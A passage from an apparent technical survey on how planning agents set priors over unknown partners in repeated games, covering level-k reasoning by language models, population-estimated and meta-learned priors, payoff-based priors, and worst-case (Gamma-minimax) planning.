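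Some of these games reveal little about how deeply a model reasons. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, level 1 and every higher level defect, so a model's choice can show at most whether it is above level 0. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) therefore built four games in which nearly every level up to 10 chooses a different action, described in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*. In one, each player asks for an amount from 50 to 70 and receives it, plus a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly two less than the opponent. Level 0 asks for 70, level 1 for 68, level 2 for 66, and so on.

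When the prompt described the opponent's level of reasoning, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B chose the exact best response in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41% to 54%, mostly because it stopped one step short. These models can thus reason several steps further than most people do.

But a planner usually has to infer its partner's level from the partner's actions. When Zhang and Sarkar replaced the description with 30 of the opponent's past actions, accuracy depended much more on the game. With the least noisy actions, it was 81% to 91% in the game of requests, 55% to 66% in a five-player version, 10% to 18% in an auction, and under 3% in a bargaining game. Against level-0 opponents, the models reasoned several steps too far even though their stated beliefs about the opponent were accurate.

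In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) compared people with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, run under 360 combinations of settings. In the guessing game, people's guesses spread over several levels, but each model's guesses clustered at one or two points. The largest model guessed 44.4 at every temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). Raising the temperature spread a model's guesses around its usual answer but didn't produce the mixture of levels found among people. Pooling models with different settings came closer to the human spread.

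Teo also had the models play ten rounds of a public goods game, in which four players each decide how much of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so a selfish player contributes nothing. People start by contributing about half their tokens and then contribute 0.91 fewer each round, but the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. Even when the prompt identified the last round, the largest model contributed its usual amount at all but one temperature. Yet when Teo stated the others' average contribution and asked for a response, the largest model matched changes in that average about as closely as people do. It could respond to a belief about the others but did not seem to revise that belief during play.

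These are small models from 2024, and stronger ones behave differently. Teo cites a benchmark by Affonso (2026) in which 25 models played 38 games. Those models did defect in the last round of a finite game, and their cooperation rates differed by a factor of 48.

The human distribution is therefore a poor prior for an AI partner. Most of the variation is between models and between games, so the planner should spread its probability over which model it faces and how that model plays this kind of game. It also should not treat several copies of one model as independent draws. If a large group of people is split evenly between guesses of 33.3 and 22.2, the average will be close to 27.8, but if the group consists of copies that all make the same guess, the average will be either 33.3 or 22.2.

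In the ten-round game, the partner's level may matter less than whether it reacts at all. Suppose the planner is sure that its partner is either a grim trigger player or a model that cooperates in every round. Cooperating until the last round earns 32 points against either. Defecting throughout earns 14 against grim trigger and 50 against the unreactive model. The planner should open by cooperating only if it thinks grim trigger is more likely. Teo's results, which differ between a direct question and actual play, do not show which partner is the better guess.

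## Priors estimated from populations of agents

A planner can use its earlier partners as evidence about the next one. Harsanyi treated each player as a draw from a hypothetical population, but sometimes the population is real, such as the drivers in a city or the programs in a tournament. The planner can then estimate its prior by counting how often each type of agent appears, instead of deriving it from indifference, simplicity or rationality.

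### Counting past partners

In the ten-round game, let θ be the share of grim trigger players in the population. A planner that knows θ would use it as p, the probability that its next partner plays grim trigger. If it doesn't know θ, it can put a prior over θ and update that prior using the partners it has met. Statisticians call this hierarchical Bayes because the planner has a prior over partners and another prior over what that prior should be.

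The usual prior for a share is a Beta distribution, the two-outcome case of the Dirichlet distribution, but its pseudo-counts now stand for imaginary past partners instead of moves. With pseudo-counts of a for grim trigger players and b for defectors, a planner that has met k grim trigger players among N partners predicts the next one with probability

p = (k + a) ÷ (N + a + b)

The planner's uncertainty about θ doesn't affect its plan for a single game, because its expected score is linear in p.

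Suppose all ten of the planner's past partners were defectors. A uniform prior, Beta(1,1), gives the next one a 1/12 chance of playing grim trigger, which is above the threshold of 1/19, so the planner starts by cooperating. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2,1/2), gives a 1/22 chance, which is below the threshold, so the planner defects. For a single share, the Jeffreys prior is the same as Bernardo's reference prior.

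| Grim trigger players met | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 8.3%, cooperate | 4.5%, defect | 0%, defect |
| 3 of 40 | 9.5%, cooperate | 8.5%, cooperate | 7.5%, cooperate |

The last column uses a simple form of empirical Bayes, in which the planner estimates θ from the record and then treats the estimate as if it were known. This works well with a long record but badly with a short one. After ten defectors, the estimate gives grim trigger a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise that probability even if the eleventh partner cooperates.

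The uniform and Jeffreys priors lead to different choices only when the observed share of grim trigger players is somewhat below 1/19 (about 5.3%), and this range narrows as the record grows. With one grim trigger player among 30 partners, for example, the estimate is 6.3% under the uniform prior and 4.8% under the Jeffreys prior. If every partner so far has been a defector, a planner with the uniform prior cooperates until it has met 17 partners, and is then indifferent. With the Jeffreys prior, it starts to defect after nine. If its tenth partner then plays grim trigger, the planner loses 18 points and can't undo the mistake in that game, but it still identifies its partner. Its estimate therefore rises to 1.5/11, or about 14%, and it cooperates with the next partner.

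The planner's estimates depend on whether it counts partners or moves. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) puts a Dirichlet prior over models of one opponent, such as its possible levels of reasoning, and adds one to a model's count whenever the opponent takes the action that the model predicted. In the ten-round game, with a starting count of one for each model, this method would give grim trigger a probability of 2/3 after a cooperative first move, while Bayes' rule would give 1. The slower update suits an opponent that may switch models during play, but it makes too little use of the evidence if the opponent never switches.

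Most populations also contain more than two types. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) used Dirichlet priors over opponents' strategies in a reduced version of poker, but a more informed prior for the full game of Texas hold'em. If a population is too varied to list, a designer can train a policy on a sample of its members.

### How a training population acts as a prior

Suppose a designer trains a policy against partners drawn at random from a distribution q, without telling the policy which partner it faces. With K sampled partners m₁ to m_K, the average return of policy π is

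(1/K) × Σ U(π, m_k)

As K grows, this average approaches Σ q(m) × U(π, m), which is V(π, q), the expected value of π under the prior q. The policy with the highest average return in training is therefore a best response to q, like the policy an exact planner would choose with q as its prior.

The policy needs a memory because the best next action depends on what the partner has done so far. It doesn't need an explicit list of models or a step that applies Bayes' rule. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes this as amortised inference. The computationally demanding part of inference happens during training, and the network's memory then keeps the summary of past observations that the policy needs.

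In the ten-round game, a policy trained to the optimum would learn to start by cooperating if grim trigger players made up 6% of its training partners, and to start by defecting if they made up 4%. The designer would therefore set a prior by choosing the mix of partners, even without writing one down.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks simple enough to compute the optimal solution. Their recurrent networks made almost the same predictions and earned almost the same rewards as the exact Bayesian solution. Separate training runs converged on similar behaviour.

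A prior over other agents can also be estimated from a population of them. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained networks to predict the actions of agents they observed on a grid. In the simplest experiment, each agent chose among five actions with fixed probabilities, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with the same pseudo-count α for every action. When α was 0.01, most agents nearly always repeated one action, and when α was 3, they mixed their actions. If an agent has moved left once, exact Bayesian inference gives it a 96% chance of moving left again when α is 0.01 and a 25% chance when α is 3.

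Networks trained on 1,000 agents from a single population came close to these exact predictions, but did worse on agents from other populations. A network trained on both populations also learned to infer which one an agent came from, which amounts to hierarchical Bayesian inference without explicitly applying Bayes' rule. If there are equal numbers of agents from each population, exact inference gives a 50% probability that an agent is from the repetitive population before it moves, and 79% after it moves left twice.

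A trained policy normally has its prior built in. *Simplex Neural Population Learning* (Liu, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) instead makes the prior an input to the network, which learns to respond to any mixture of a set of opponents. In a bidding game with five cards, the policy earned nearly as much as an exact best response when given the true mixture. It did markedly worse when given equal weights, although the gap narrowed as the true mixture became more even. In a game of up to 500 steps, in which players collect items before a final confrontation, equal weights worked surprisingly well because players could learn about each other before committing themselves. As with grim trigger and tit for tat, the prior mattered more when early moves were hard to undo.

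### Where trained policies fall short of Bayes

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) states that the network must be expressive enough and training must find the global optimum for a trained policy to approximate the Bayes-optimal one. Mikulik and colleagues note that the network must be able to represent every distinct state that the optimal policy uses, and that nobody knows how to measure a network's effective capacity precisely. Their agents with reduced memory could not retain enough information to perform optimally.

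The ten-round game shows how training can miss the optimum even when the network is large enough. If 6% of partners play grim trigger, cooperating first is better by an average of only 0.14 points per game. It gains 18 points against those partners and loses one point against the rest, so the signal is very noisy. A designer who compared the two openings on the same partners would need about 4,200 of them before the average difference reached twice its standard error. With only ten training partners, there is a 54% chance that none of them play grim trigger.

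Too few training tasks can also limit the prior a network learns. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reviews experiments on networks that learn linear regression from examples in their input. Below a critical level of task diversity, the networks behave as if every new task were one of the training tasks. Above that level, they approach the best general solution. Similarly, when Liu, Lanctot and colleagues tested their policy against opponents from a separately trained population, the policy represented them as the most similar opponents from its own training.

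A policy can get good rewards without having consistent beliefs. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested transformers trained to choose the best option in bandit problems. Under ideal conditions, such a transformer would perform Thompson sampling, which requires two properties. First, reordering past observations must not change its choice probabilities when the order carries no information. Second, if the transformer simulates its own future observations, its later choice probabilities must on average equal its current ones, because an agent that expects its beliefs to move in a particular direction should already have moved them.

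The transformers that Chen and colleagues trained consistently violated both properties, even when their rewards were close to those of Thompson sampling. The test on simulated futures also applies to repeated games, but the reordering test does not apply directly, because the order of moves often matters. For example, a grim trigger player normally defects after the planner's first defection but not before it.

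The gap may exist partly because training does little to improve responses to rare partners. If one partner in a thousand plays grim trigger, a policy that provokes every such partner lowers its average return by only 0.018 points. A policy can therefore score almost perfectly in training and still respond badly to the partner it meets.

### From diverse partners to mutual cooperation

So far, the training partners have been fixed. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, February 2026) studies what happens when some of the partners are learning too.

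Weis and colleagues have agents play a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, both players get 1 point if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. A learning agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a "tabular" agent with a fixed policy. Each tabular policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Weis and colleagues draw each probability uniformly between 0 and 1. The learning agents have to infer from their partner's moves which kind of agent it is.

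Weis and colleagues tried two learning methods: advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a method they call predictive policy improvement (PPI). PPI trains a network to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own actions. The agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead, shifts probability towards actions with better simulated results, plays, and retrains the network on the new games.

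With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting against each other if Weis and colleagues removed the tabular agents, or if the researchers told each agent at the start that its partner was another learner or which tabular policy it faced. Cooperation therefore required both diverse partners and a need for the agents to work out whom they were playing.

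With these payoffs, always cooperating earns more in the long run than always defecting against only about 7% of the tabular agents, so rewards from those agents do not explain why the learning agents learn to cooperate. Before training had converged, the learning agents mostly defected once they had identified a tabular partner that did not play something like tit for tat. Weis and colleagues instead explain the result in three steps, which they tested separately.

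Weis and colleagues first trained a PPI agent against tabular agents only, and it learned to identify its partner and adapt to it within a single game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation the other player's best response while keeping more than an equal share of the gains. This was possible because the frozen agent adapted to its partner. When they repeated the experiment with A2C, the extorting agent earned about 1.25 points per round, more than mutual cooperation yields, compared with about 0.9 for the PPI version.

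Finally, they trained two extorting agents against each other. Each agent's extortion attempts made the other more cooperative within a game, and further training strengthened this tendency until both cooperated. The PPI agents reached cooperation reliably, but some pairs of A2C agents later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

This is good evidence that a population of partners can change how agents treat one another, not only how well they predict one another. But the networks were small and the experiments covered only one game, so the hope that the method will scale to large models is still untested.

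The training distribution that the designer chooses is only a starting prior, because half of it consists of agents whose policies change during training. With PPI, an agent's predictions determine its policy, its policy affects the games it plays, and those games become the data for its next predictions. Weis and colleagues call a stable point of this loop a predictive equilibrium, in which each agent's model is the best available predictor of the games that the agents' own policies produce. They proved that a local equilibrium exists under standard assumptions, but a global one need not exist unless agents can randomise over models.

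### When one offer moves beliefs too far

The GLEE competition scores agents on bargaining, negotiation and persuasion against a shared pool of people and AI systems. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, October 2026) describes an entry that estimates hidden traits of its opponents during play.

In the bargaining game, two players take turns to propose how to split a sum of money, and delay makes it worth less to them. A player's discount factor δ measures patience: at 0.9, money loses a tenth of its value to the player with each round of delay. In the standard theory for a game with no fixed end, the player who makes the proposal should keep a share of

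(1 − δ_opponent) ÷ (1 − δ_own × δ_opponent)

Arnold's agent doesn't know its opponent's discount factor, so it starts with equal weights on ten values between 0.5 and 0.99. Five of the ten are 0.9 or higher, so this prior already favours patient opponents. Its mean is 0.819, whereas evenly spaced values over the same range would have a mean of 0.745.

In one game, a single demand from the opponent moved the agent's estimate of the opponent's discount factor from 0.819 to 0.92. For an agent whose own discount factor is 0.9, that would reduce the share it should keep from 69% to 47%. Arnold reports that the jump turned a fair opening into a large concession. The opponents that caused such jumps were erratic or reversed their earlier concessions, so their offers were weak evidence of any fixed level of patience.

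Arnold's remedy was to pull each update back towards the previous belief:

new belief = (1 − m) × updated belief + m × previous belief, where m = 3/(3 + n)

Here n is the number of updates so far, including the current one. The previous belief gets a weight of 75% at the first update, 60% at the second and 50% at the third. The same demand would now move the estimate only to 0.844. Against a rational opponent whose discount factor was not on the list, the change cut the average error after three consistent offers from 0.053 to 0.023.

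This departs from Bayes' rule for the agent's own models, but a better set of models would produce something similar. If the agent allowed for the chance that an offer was erratic and carried no information, its new belief would be exactly such a mixture, with m equal to the probability that the offer was erratic. That probability would be higher for offers that none of the listed discount factors predicted well, whereas Arnold's m depends only on the number of updates.

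The persuasion game shows why a planner needs to know which traits persist. When Arnold's agent is the buyer, it estimates the chance of a good product with the same formula as a Beta prior, using 20 pseudo-counts. An early version bought again from sellers it had stopped trusting, because each product's quality was drawn independently, even though a seller's honesty persisted from one product to the next. In 102 games, only 4.2% of these purchases were good, compared with 76.3% of purchases from trusted sellers, so Arnold removed the feature.

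Overall, modeling opponents brought little measurable benefit. Arnold tested the agent against 11 kinds of synthetic opponent. Replacing the agent's estimates with fixed priors changed its average score from 0.238 to 0.234 in bargaining and from −0.251 to −0.262 in negotiation, and both changes were within the noise. In persuasion, the fixed prior scored higher, at 0.312 compared with 0.269. Arnold attributes this to deliberate caution about deceptive sellers, which loses more than it gains when few sellers deceive. But Arnold also designed the synthetic opponents, so the scores depend on that choice of population too. In the competition, the agent finished 55th of 198.

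### When the population is the wrong one

A record of past partners is useful only if future partners resemble them. Suppose a planner with a uniform prior has met one grim trigger player among 200 partners, so it estimates a probability of about 1% that the next partner is one too, and defects. If the share of grim trigger players then jumps to 20%, the planner will typically meet about 59 more partners before it cooperates, and lose about 165 points in the meantime. A planner with a shorter record would adapt faster. Counting only recent partners also speeds up adaptation, but makes the estimate noisier when the population is stable.

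Partners may also change because of what the planner does. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) reports large gains over equilibrium play when an opponent has a fixed strategy drawn from a known prior, but leaves opponents that change or fall outside the prior to future work. Garrido-Merchán similarly notes that, during training, an agent can treat the others as part of its environment while their policies are frozen, but not while they are all learning. The extortion experiment shows one danger, since the new agent exploited the frozen agent's skill at adapting to its partner.

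The planner's own behaviour can also bias the record. If a partner cooperates only after three cooperative moves in a row, a planner that always defects will count it as a defector. A record of 200 defectors might therefore include many partners that would have cooperated, and adding more partners would not reveal the error.

Training on diverse partners still requires choosing a prior, because someone has to decide what counts as diverse. Weis and colleagues draw tabular agents uniformly, so only about one in 100,000 has all five probabilities within 0.1 of grim trigger's, and the same is true for tit for tat. A designer who expects the trained agent to meet such partners has to add them and decide how many to add, unless an adversarial procedure sets the weights.

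Adding unusual partners also has a drawback. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, studied networks that learn new numerical tasks from examples in their input. Training distributions with heavier tails, which include extreme tasks more often, made the networks better at identifying unfamiliar tasks but worse at generalising when training data were scarce. If the same holds for partners, a designer with limited training data has to choose between preparing a planner for unfamiliar partners and preparing it well for the ones it will usually meet.

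## Priors chosen for the payoffs they produce

A planner with no record of earlier partners can still calculate the payoff it could get with each candidate partner. In the ten-round game, it can get 32 points with a grim trigger player but only 10 with a defector. Albrecht and colleagues used such calculations to set priors. Some of their priors favour models that would allow the planner high payoffs, and others are meant to limit its losses if it plans for the wrong model.

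### How the experiments worked

In the 78 games, each player ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties, and the ranks serve as payoffs. The set contains every strategically distinct game of this form. Both players have the same favourite outcome in 21 of the games, and in the other 57 they have to find some compromise.

In each play, the planner received a list of ten models, one of which was its partner's true model. Albrecht and colleagues generated the models in three ways:

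- Leaders, followers and trigger agents each aim for a short sequence of joint actions. A leader punishes a partner that deviates from the sequence, a follower does not, and a trigger agent punishes forever, much like grim trigger.
- Decision trees choose an action based on the planner's last three moves.
- Small neural networks turn the last two rounds into a probability for each action.

They bred the trees and networks by simulated evolution, rewarding high payoffs and differences from the rest of the population.

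The partner was either a randomly generated model, which played for 100 rounds, or one of two learners, which played for 10,000. One learner used fictitious play, and the other used a version that kept separate counts for each outcome of the previous round. Albrecht and colleagues repeated every game ten times against each kind of partner, with the planner looking one, three or five rounds ahead. For the learners, they left out games in which the partner had an action that was best whatever the planner did, since a learner would simply play it. This left 48 games for the learners, and the prisoner's dilemma was played only against random models.

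### From payoffs to probabilities

Two of the ten priors ignore payoffs. One weights all models equally. The other picks half of the models at random, gives each of them a probability of 0.0001, and splits the remaining probability evenly among the other half. This random prior is a control, because if it did as well as the payoff-based priors, their advantage might come merely from concentrating probability on fewer models.

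Four "value priors" give each model a score ψ(m) and raise it to the tenth power to magnify the differences:

prior(m) = ψ(m)^10 ÷ Σ over all models m′ of ψ(m′)^10

The score is based on total payoffs, assuming the planner plays optimally against m. The utility prior uses the planner's total, the Stackelberg prior the partner's, the welfare prior the sum of the two, and the fairness prior their product. Albrecht and colleagues counted payoffs over five rounds, but the scores below cover all ten rounds of the running example.

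| Prior | Score for grim trigger | Score for the defector | Odds in favour of grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 32 | 10 | 113,000 to 1 |
| Stackelberg | 27 | 10 | 21,000 to 1 |
| Welfare | 59 | 20 | 50,000 to 1 |
| Fairness | 864 | 100 | 2.3 billion to 1 |

The utility prior gives grim trigger a probability of about 0.99999, so the planner cooperates first. Without the tenth power, the probability would be 32/42, or about 0.76.

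The other four priors come from a linear programme, a standard method for minimising a quantity subject to linear constraints. Let L(m, m′) be the planner's loss if it plans for model m′ when its partner's true model is m. The programme finds the probabilities p that make the limit l as small as possible, subject to

Σ over m′ of L(m, m′) × p(m′) ≤ l for every model m

The four versions measure loss in the same four quantities as the value priors. In the ten-round game, a planner that prepares for a defector and meets a grim trigger player loses 18 points. One that prepares for grim trigger and meets a defector loses 1 point if it corrects its model after the first round. With p as the probability of grim trigger, the constraints are 18(1 − p) ≤ l and p ≤ l. The smallest l occurs when 18(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 18/19, or about 95%. If the planner kept the wrong model for the whole game,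 as Albrecht and colleagues' definition implies, it would lose 9 points against the defector, and p would be 2/3. The planner cooperates first with either value of p.

The programme treats the planner as if it drew one model at random from the prior and planned for that model alone. Albrecht and colleagues acknowledge that their planner instead averages over all the models, so the limit l may be wrong. It is wrong in the example, where the limit is 18/19 of a point, but a planner with this prior always cooperates first and so loses a full point whenever it meets a defector.

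### What they found

The choice of prior changed long-run payoffs for every kind of model, partner and game, and many of the differences were statistically significant, though not necessarily large. In three examples that Albrecht and colleagues plot, the planner's average payoffs under the ten priors differ by at most about 0.12, 0.10 and 0.18 points, on a scale from 1 to 4. In some games without conflict, they differ by at most 0.02 points, because the planner earns nearly the maximum under every prior. But a difference of 0.1 points per round adds up to 1,000 points over 10,000 rounds, and the differences persisted long after the planner had identified its partner.

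Planning further ahead reduced the effect of the prior when the planner used leader and follower models against fictitious play in games without conflict, because the planner could work out how to recover from a bad opening. It increased the effect with neural networks in games with conflict. Albrecht and colleagues explain that two models may behave alike for a few rounds and differ only later, so a planner that doesn't look far ahead opens the same way whichever model it considers more likely. Similarly, in the ten-round game, a planner that looks only one round ahead defects whatever its prior.

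Albrecht and colleagues were most intrigued that the payoff-based priors had consistent effects. The utility prior raised the planner's payoffs, while the Stackelberg prior raised the partner's payoffs, total welfare and fairness. The welfare and fairness priors had similar but less consistent effects to the Stackelberg prior, and the linear-programme versions gave similar results. The random prior did not differ consistently from equal weights on any measure, so concentrating on fewer models does not explain the effects of the payoff-based priors.

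They conclude that designers might no longer need to set priors by hand. Their evidence for consistency is a count of how often, in blocks of 5 or 100 rounds, a prior did significantly better than equal weights, which gives little indication of how much better it did. A designer would still have to choose the list of models, the quantity to maximise, the number of rounds to count, and the exponent.

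### Is it still a belief?

A probability of 0.99999 would normally require a great deal of evidence, and here there is none. For subjectivists such as Kadane and Larkey, a prior expresses what an agent believes. The statistician Leonard Savage gave this view a foundation when he proved, as *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011) recounts, that preferences satisfying certain axioms of rationality imply both probabilities and utilities. An agent's probabilities then show in the bets it would accept. A planner that believed the utility prior would risk nearly 100,000 points to win one point by betting that its partner will cooperate in round one.

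The utility prior also mixes beliefs with preferences, which Savage's theory separates. If someone changed the planner's payoffs, the planner would change its opinion of a stranger even though it had learned nothing new about them. For example, adding 10 points to every payoff in every round leaves all the planner's best responses unchanged, but it raises the scores to 132 and 110 and lowers the probability of grim trigger from 0.99999 to 0.86. The linear-programme prior would stay the same because it depends only on differences between payoffs.

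Albrecht and colleagues accept that, before seeing any evidence, the planner has no reason to think one model more likely than another, and they do not present their priors as beliefs. They suggest an analogy with "optimism in the face of uncertainty", a principle from reinforcement learning under which an agent treats options it hasn't tried as if they were as good as its evidence allows. Under the utility prior, the planner starts by acting as if its partner follows one of the most rewarding models on the list. If this is wrong, the planner soon learns the partner's true model and adjusts, though it may not recover everything it lost.

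Such optimism can help an agent explore. An agent that wrongly expects a good result from an action will try it and find out, but one that wrongly expects a bad result may never try it. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, proved that an optimistic agent eventually acts optimally in any finite class of deterministic environments. According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), they later gave a general account of rational agents that justifies optimism, and showed that maximising expected utility alone can be strictly worse.

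The utility prior helps, for example, when the partner cooperates only after three cooperative moves in a row. A planner that gives this partner a probability below 3/16 never tests for it. The utility prior scores this partner 23 and the defector 10, which gives this partner a probability of 0.9998, so the planner runs the test.

A subjectivist can answer that a planner maximising expected payoff under its own beliefs has already taken the value of testing into account. If it thinks the responsive partner is that unlikely, it is right not to test. This answer is correct for a planner that calculates exactly, and it helps interpret the 2015 results. In the plays against random models, Albrecht and colleagues generated the true model the same way as the nine others, so equal weights were the correct prior. A planner that found the exact best policy under that prior would, by definition, have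 the highest possible average payoff. If the utility prior did better than equal weights over whole plays, it must have been compensating for the planner's short horizon.

In the ten-round game, a planner can easily earn more with a distorted prior than with the correct one. Suppose 10% of partners play grim trigger and the planner looks only two rounds ahead. With the correct prior, it opens by defecting, because it cooperates only if the probability of grim trigger is above 1/3. Opening with cooperation would earn 11.3 points on average, compared with 10.4 for defecting. The utility prior exaggerates the probability of grim trigger enough to make the planner cooperate. On this reading, the prior is a setting of the algorithm, like the planning horizon. The planner still updates by Bayes' rule, but the probabilities it starts from are no longer its beliefs. A designer who could make the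 planner look further ahead would have less reason to distort the prior.

### Where optimism goes wrong

The utility prior depends on the best total the planner could get against each partner, but not on what it would lose by planning for the wrong one. In the ten-round game this does little harm, because cooperating with a defector loses only one point. Suppose a lone cooperator gets −100 instead of 0. The best totals against the two partners are still 32 and 10, so the utility prior still gives grim trigger 0.99999 and the planner cooperates. If its partner is a defector, the planner now gets 101 points less than it would by defecting throughout, so it should cooperate only if grim trigger has a probability above 101/119, or about 85%. The linear-programme prior does change with the payoff, giving grim trigger 18/119, or about 15%, so the planner defects.

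With two models and two candidate plans, as here, the linear-programme prior always leads to the plan with the smaller worst loss. This is close to planning against a worst-case prior, the subject of the next section. Listing copies of a model also doesn't change the total weight it receives. With 20 identical defectors in the original game, grim trigger still gets 18/19, whereas equal weights give it 1/21.

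Optimism can also lead the planner to expect the wrong kind of partner. Suppose the original list also includes a partner that cooperates unconditionally. The planner can get 50 points by defecting against it in every round, so the utility prior gives this partner a probability of 98.9% and grim trigger only 1.1%. The planner therefore defects, and if the partner is a grim trigger player, it ends up with 14 points instead of 32. The theorem of Sunehag and Hutter does not rule out this mistake. Defecting forever is optimal once the planner has provoked its partner, so the planner can come to act optimally even though its first defection has already lowered the score it can reach.

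The Stackelberg prior avoids this trap by ruling out unconditional cooperators. Such an agent gets nothing when the planner exploits it, so its score and its probability are both zero. The planner then cooperates first, but its prior excludes a partner it could meet. This could not happen in the games in the 2015 study, because their lowest payoff was 1.

Optimism can be self-fulfilling when the partner also forms expectations. In the two-player stag hunt, the most a hunter can get is 4 if the other hunts stag and 3 if the other hunts hare. The utility prior puts the probability that the other hunts stag at about 95%, well above the 75% needed to make hunting stag worthwhile. Two hunters with this prior both hunt stag and get 4 each, but a hunter with this prior gets nothing if the partner hunts hare. Harsanyi and Selten's starting prior of 25% leads both hunters to hunt hare.

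Yildiz (2007), in *Wishful Thinking in Strategic Environments*, studied wishful thinkers, who expect the highest payoff consistent with what they know about the other players' strategies. The utility prior approaches wishful thinking as its exponent grows. Yildiz proved that every Nash equilibrium in which players don't randomise is consistent with common knowledge that everyone thinks wishfully. In the stag hunt, one such equilibrium has both players hunting hare, so wishful thinking alone doesn't guarantee the better outcome.

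### Evidence since 2015

The original experiments covered only two-player games with two actions, and the planner always had the true model on its list. A later section covers the problems that arise when the true model is missing. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) discuss the same experiments in a longer article, *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*. They expect the main findings to hold in games whose state changes during play, because the changing state can be represented as the moves of an additional player. This argument makes the expectation plausible, but they did not test it on such games.

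More recent experiments confirm that a prior can have lasting effects. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) had pairs of agents play 5,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Noise flipped each intended move with a fixed probability, so a defection could be deliberate or accidental. Each agent knew this probability, tried to infer its partner's intentions, and learned how those intentions depended on earlier play. Mahadew and Shock compared three Dirichlet priors over the partner's responses and measured how often both agents cooperated.

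| Prior | 5% noise | 10% noise | 15% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours reciprocity | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Uniform | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Favours defection | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.14 |

With 15% noise, agents whose prior favoured reciprocity scored 2.81 points per round, compared with 2.11 for the uniform prior and 1.71 for the prior that favoured defection. Mahadew and Shock attribute the gap to how long each agent expects its partner's good intentions to last. Under the uniform prior with 10% noise, agents came to expect a cooperative partner to remain cooperative with probability 0.907 per round, or 0.61 over the five rounds they looked ahead. With 15% noise, these probabilities fell to 0.761 and 0.26. An agent that thinks its partner will probably turn hostile within its planning horizon retaliates, its partner correctly reads this as deliberate, and cooperation collapses. A prior that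 favours reciprocity starts agents further from the point where they expect hostility and retaliate.

This supports the claim that priors matter, and it fits the case for optimism when noise is high. But at 5% noise, the prior that favoured defection did slightly better than the one that favoured reciprocity, so optimism was not always best. Mahadew and Shock also gave both agents the same prior, which they chose by hand rather than calculated from payoffs. Their agents valued information for its own sake as well as for the points it could bring. The experiment therefore doesn't show how one optimistic planner would do against a stranger.

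*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) compares learning algorithms that can compete or collude, and interprets an optimistic or pessimistic starting point as a prior belief about the opponent. An algorithm does well to start optimistically and learn fast if its opponent also treats cooperation as possible. If the opponent is likely to exploit it, the algorithm does better to start pessimistically, learn slowly, or both. The best degree of optimism therefore depends on which opponents the planner is likely to face, which is what its prior was supposed to specify.

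Neither of these works tests Albrecht and colleagues' more ambitious claim, that a formula based on payoffs can replace a prior set by hand. Recent methods for card games and other games with hidden information don't use such formulas either. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* assumes the prior is known. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses fixed Dirichlet priors, with separate pseudo-counts for each situation in which the opponent has to act. If the recorded games contain no evidence about a situation, the method predicts the action probabilities that the prior makes most likely, whatever the planner stands to gain or lose there.

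## Planning against the worst-case prior

Each principle discussed so far supplies one prior, and the planner acts as if that prior were right. In robust Bayesian analysis, the planner instead keeps a set of priors, usually written Γ, and looks for a plan that does well enough under all of them. In the ten-round game, for example, a planner might assume only that between 2% and 20% of partners play grim trigger.

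The standard way to choose a plan is the Γ-minimax rule, which *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) traces to a 1951 paper by the statistician Herbert Robbins. For each policy, the planner finds the lowest expected payoff under any prior in the set. It then picks the policy for which this figure is highest:

max over π of min over b in Γ of V(π, b)

In *Γ-Minimax*, Vidakovic (2000) places the rule between two older ones. If Γ contains a single prior, the planner maximises its expected payoff. If Γ contains every possible distribution, the planner prepares for the worst partner on its list and needs no prior.

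In the ten-round game, both opening moves earn less as grim trigger players become rarer, so the worst prior in the range from 2% to 20% is 2%. Under that prior, cooperating first is worth 9.46 points and defecting first is worth 10.08, so the planner defects. It would cooperate only if the whole range were above the threshold of 1/19, or about 5.3%.

### A game against nature

Suppose Γ contains every distribution over the planner's list of partners. The planner then plays a zero-sum game against an imaginary opponent that game theorists call nature. Nature picks the prior, and the planner picks the policy. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) studies this game for an agent in an unknown environment.

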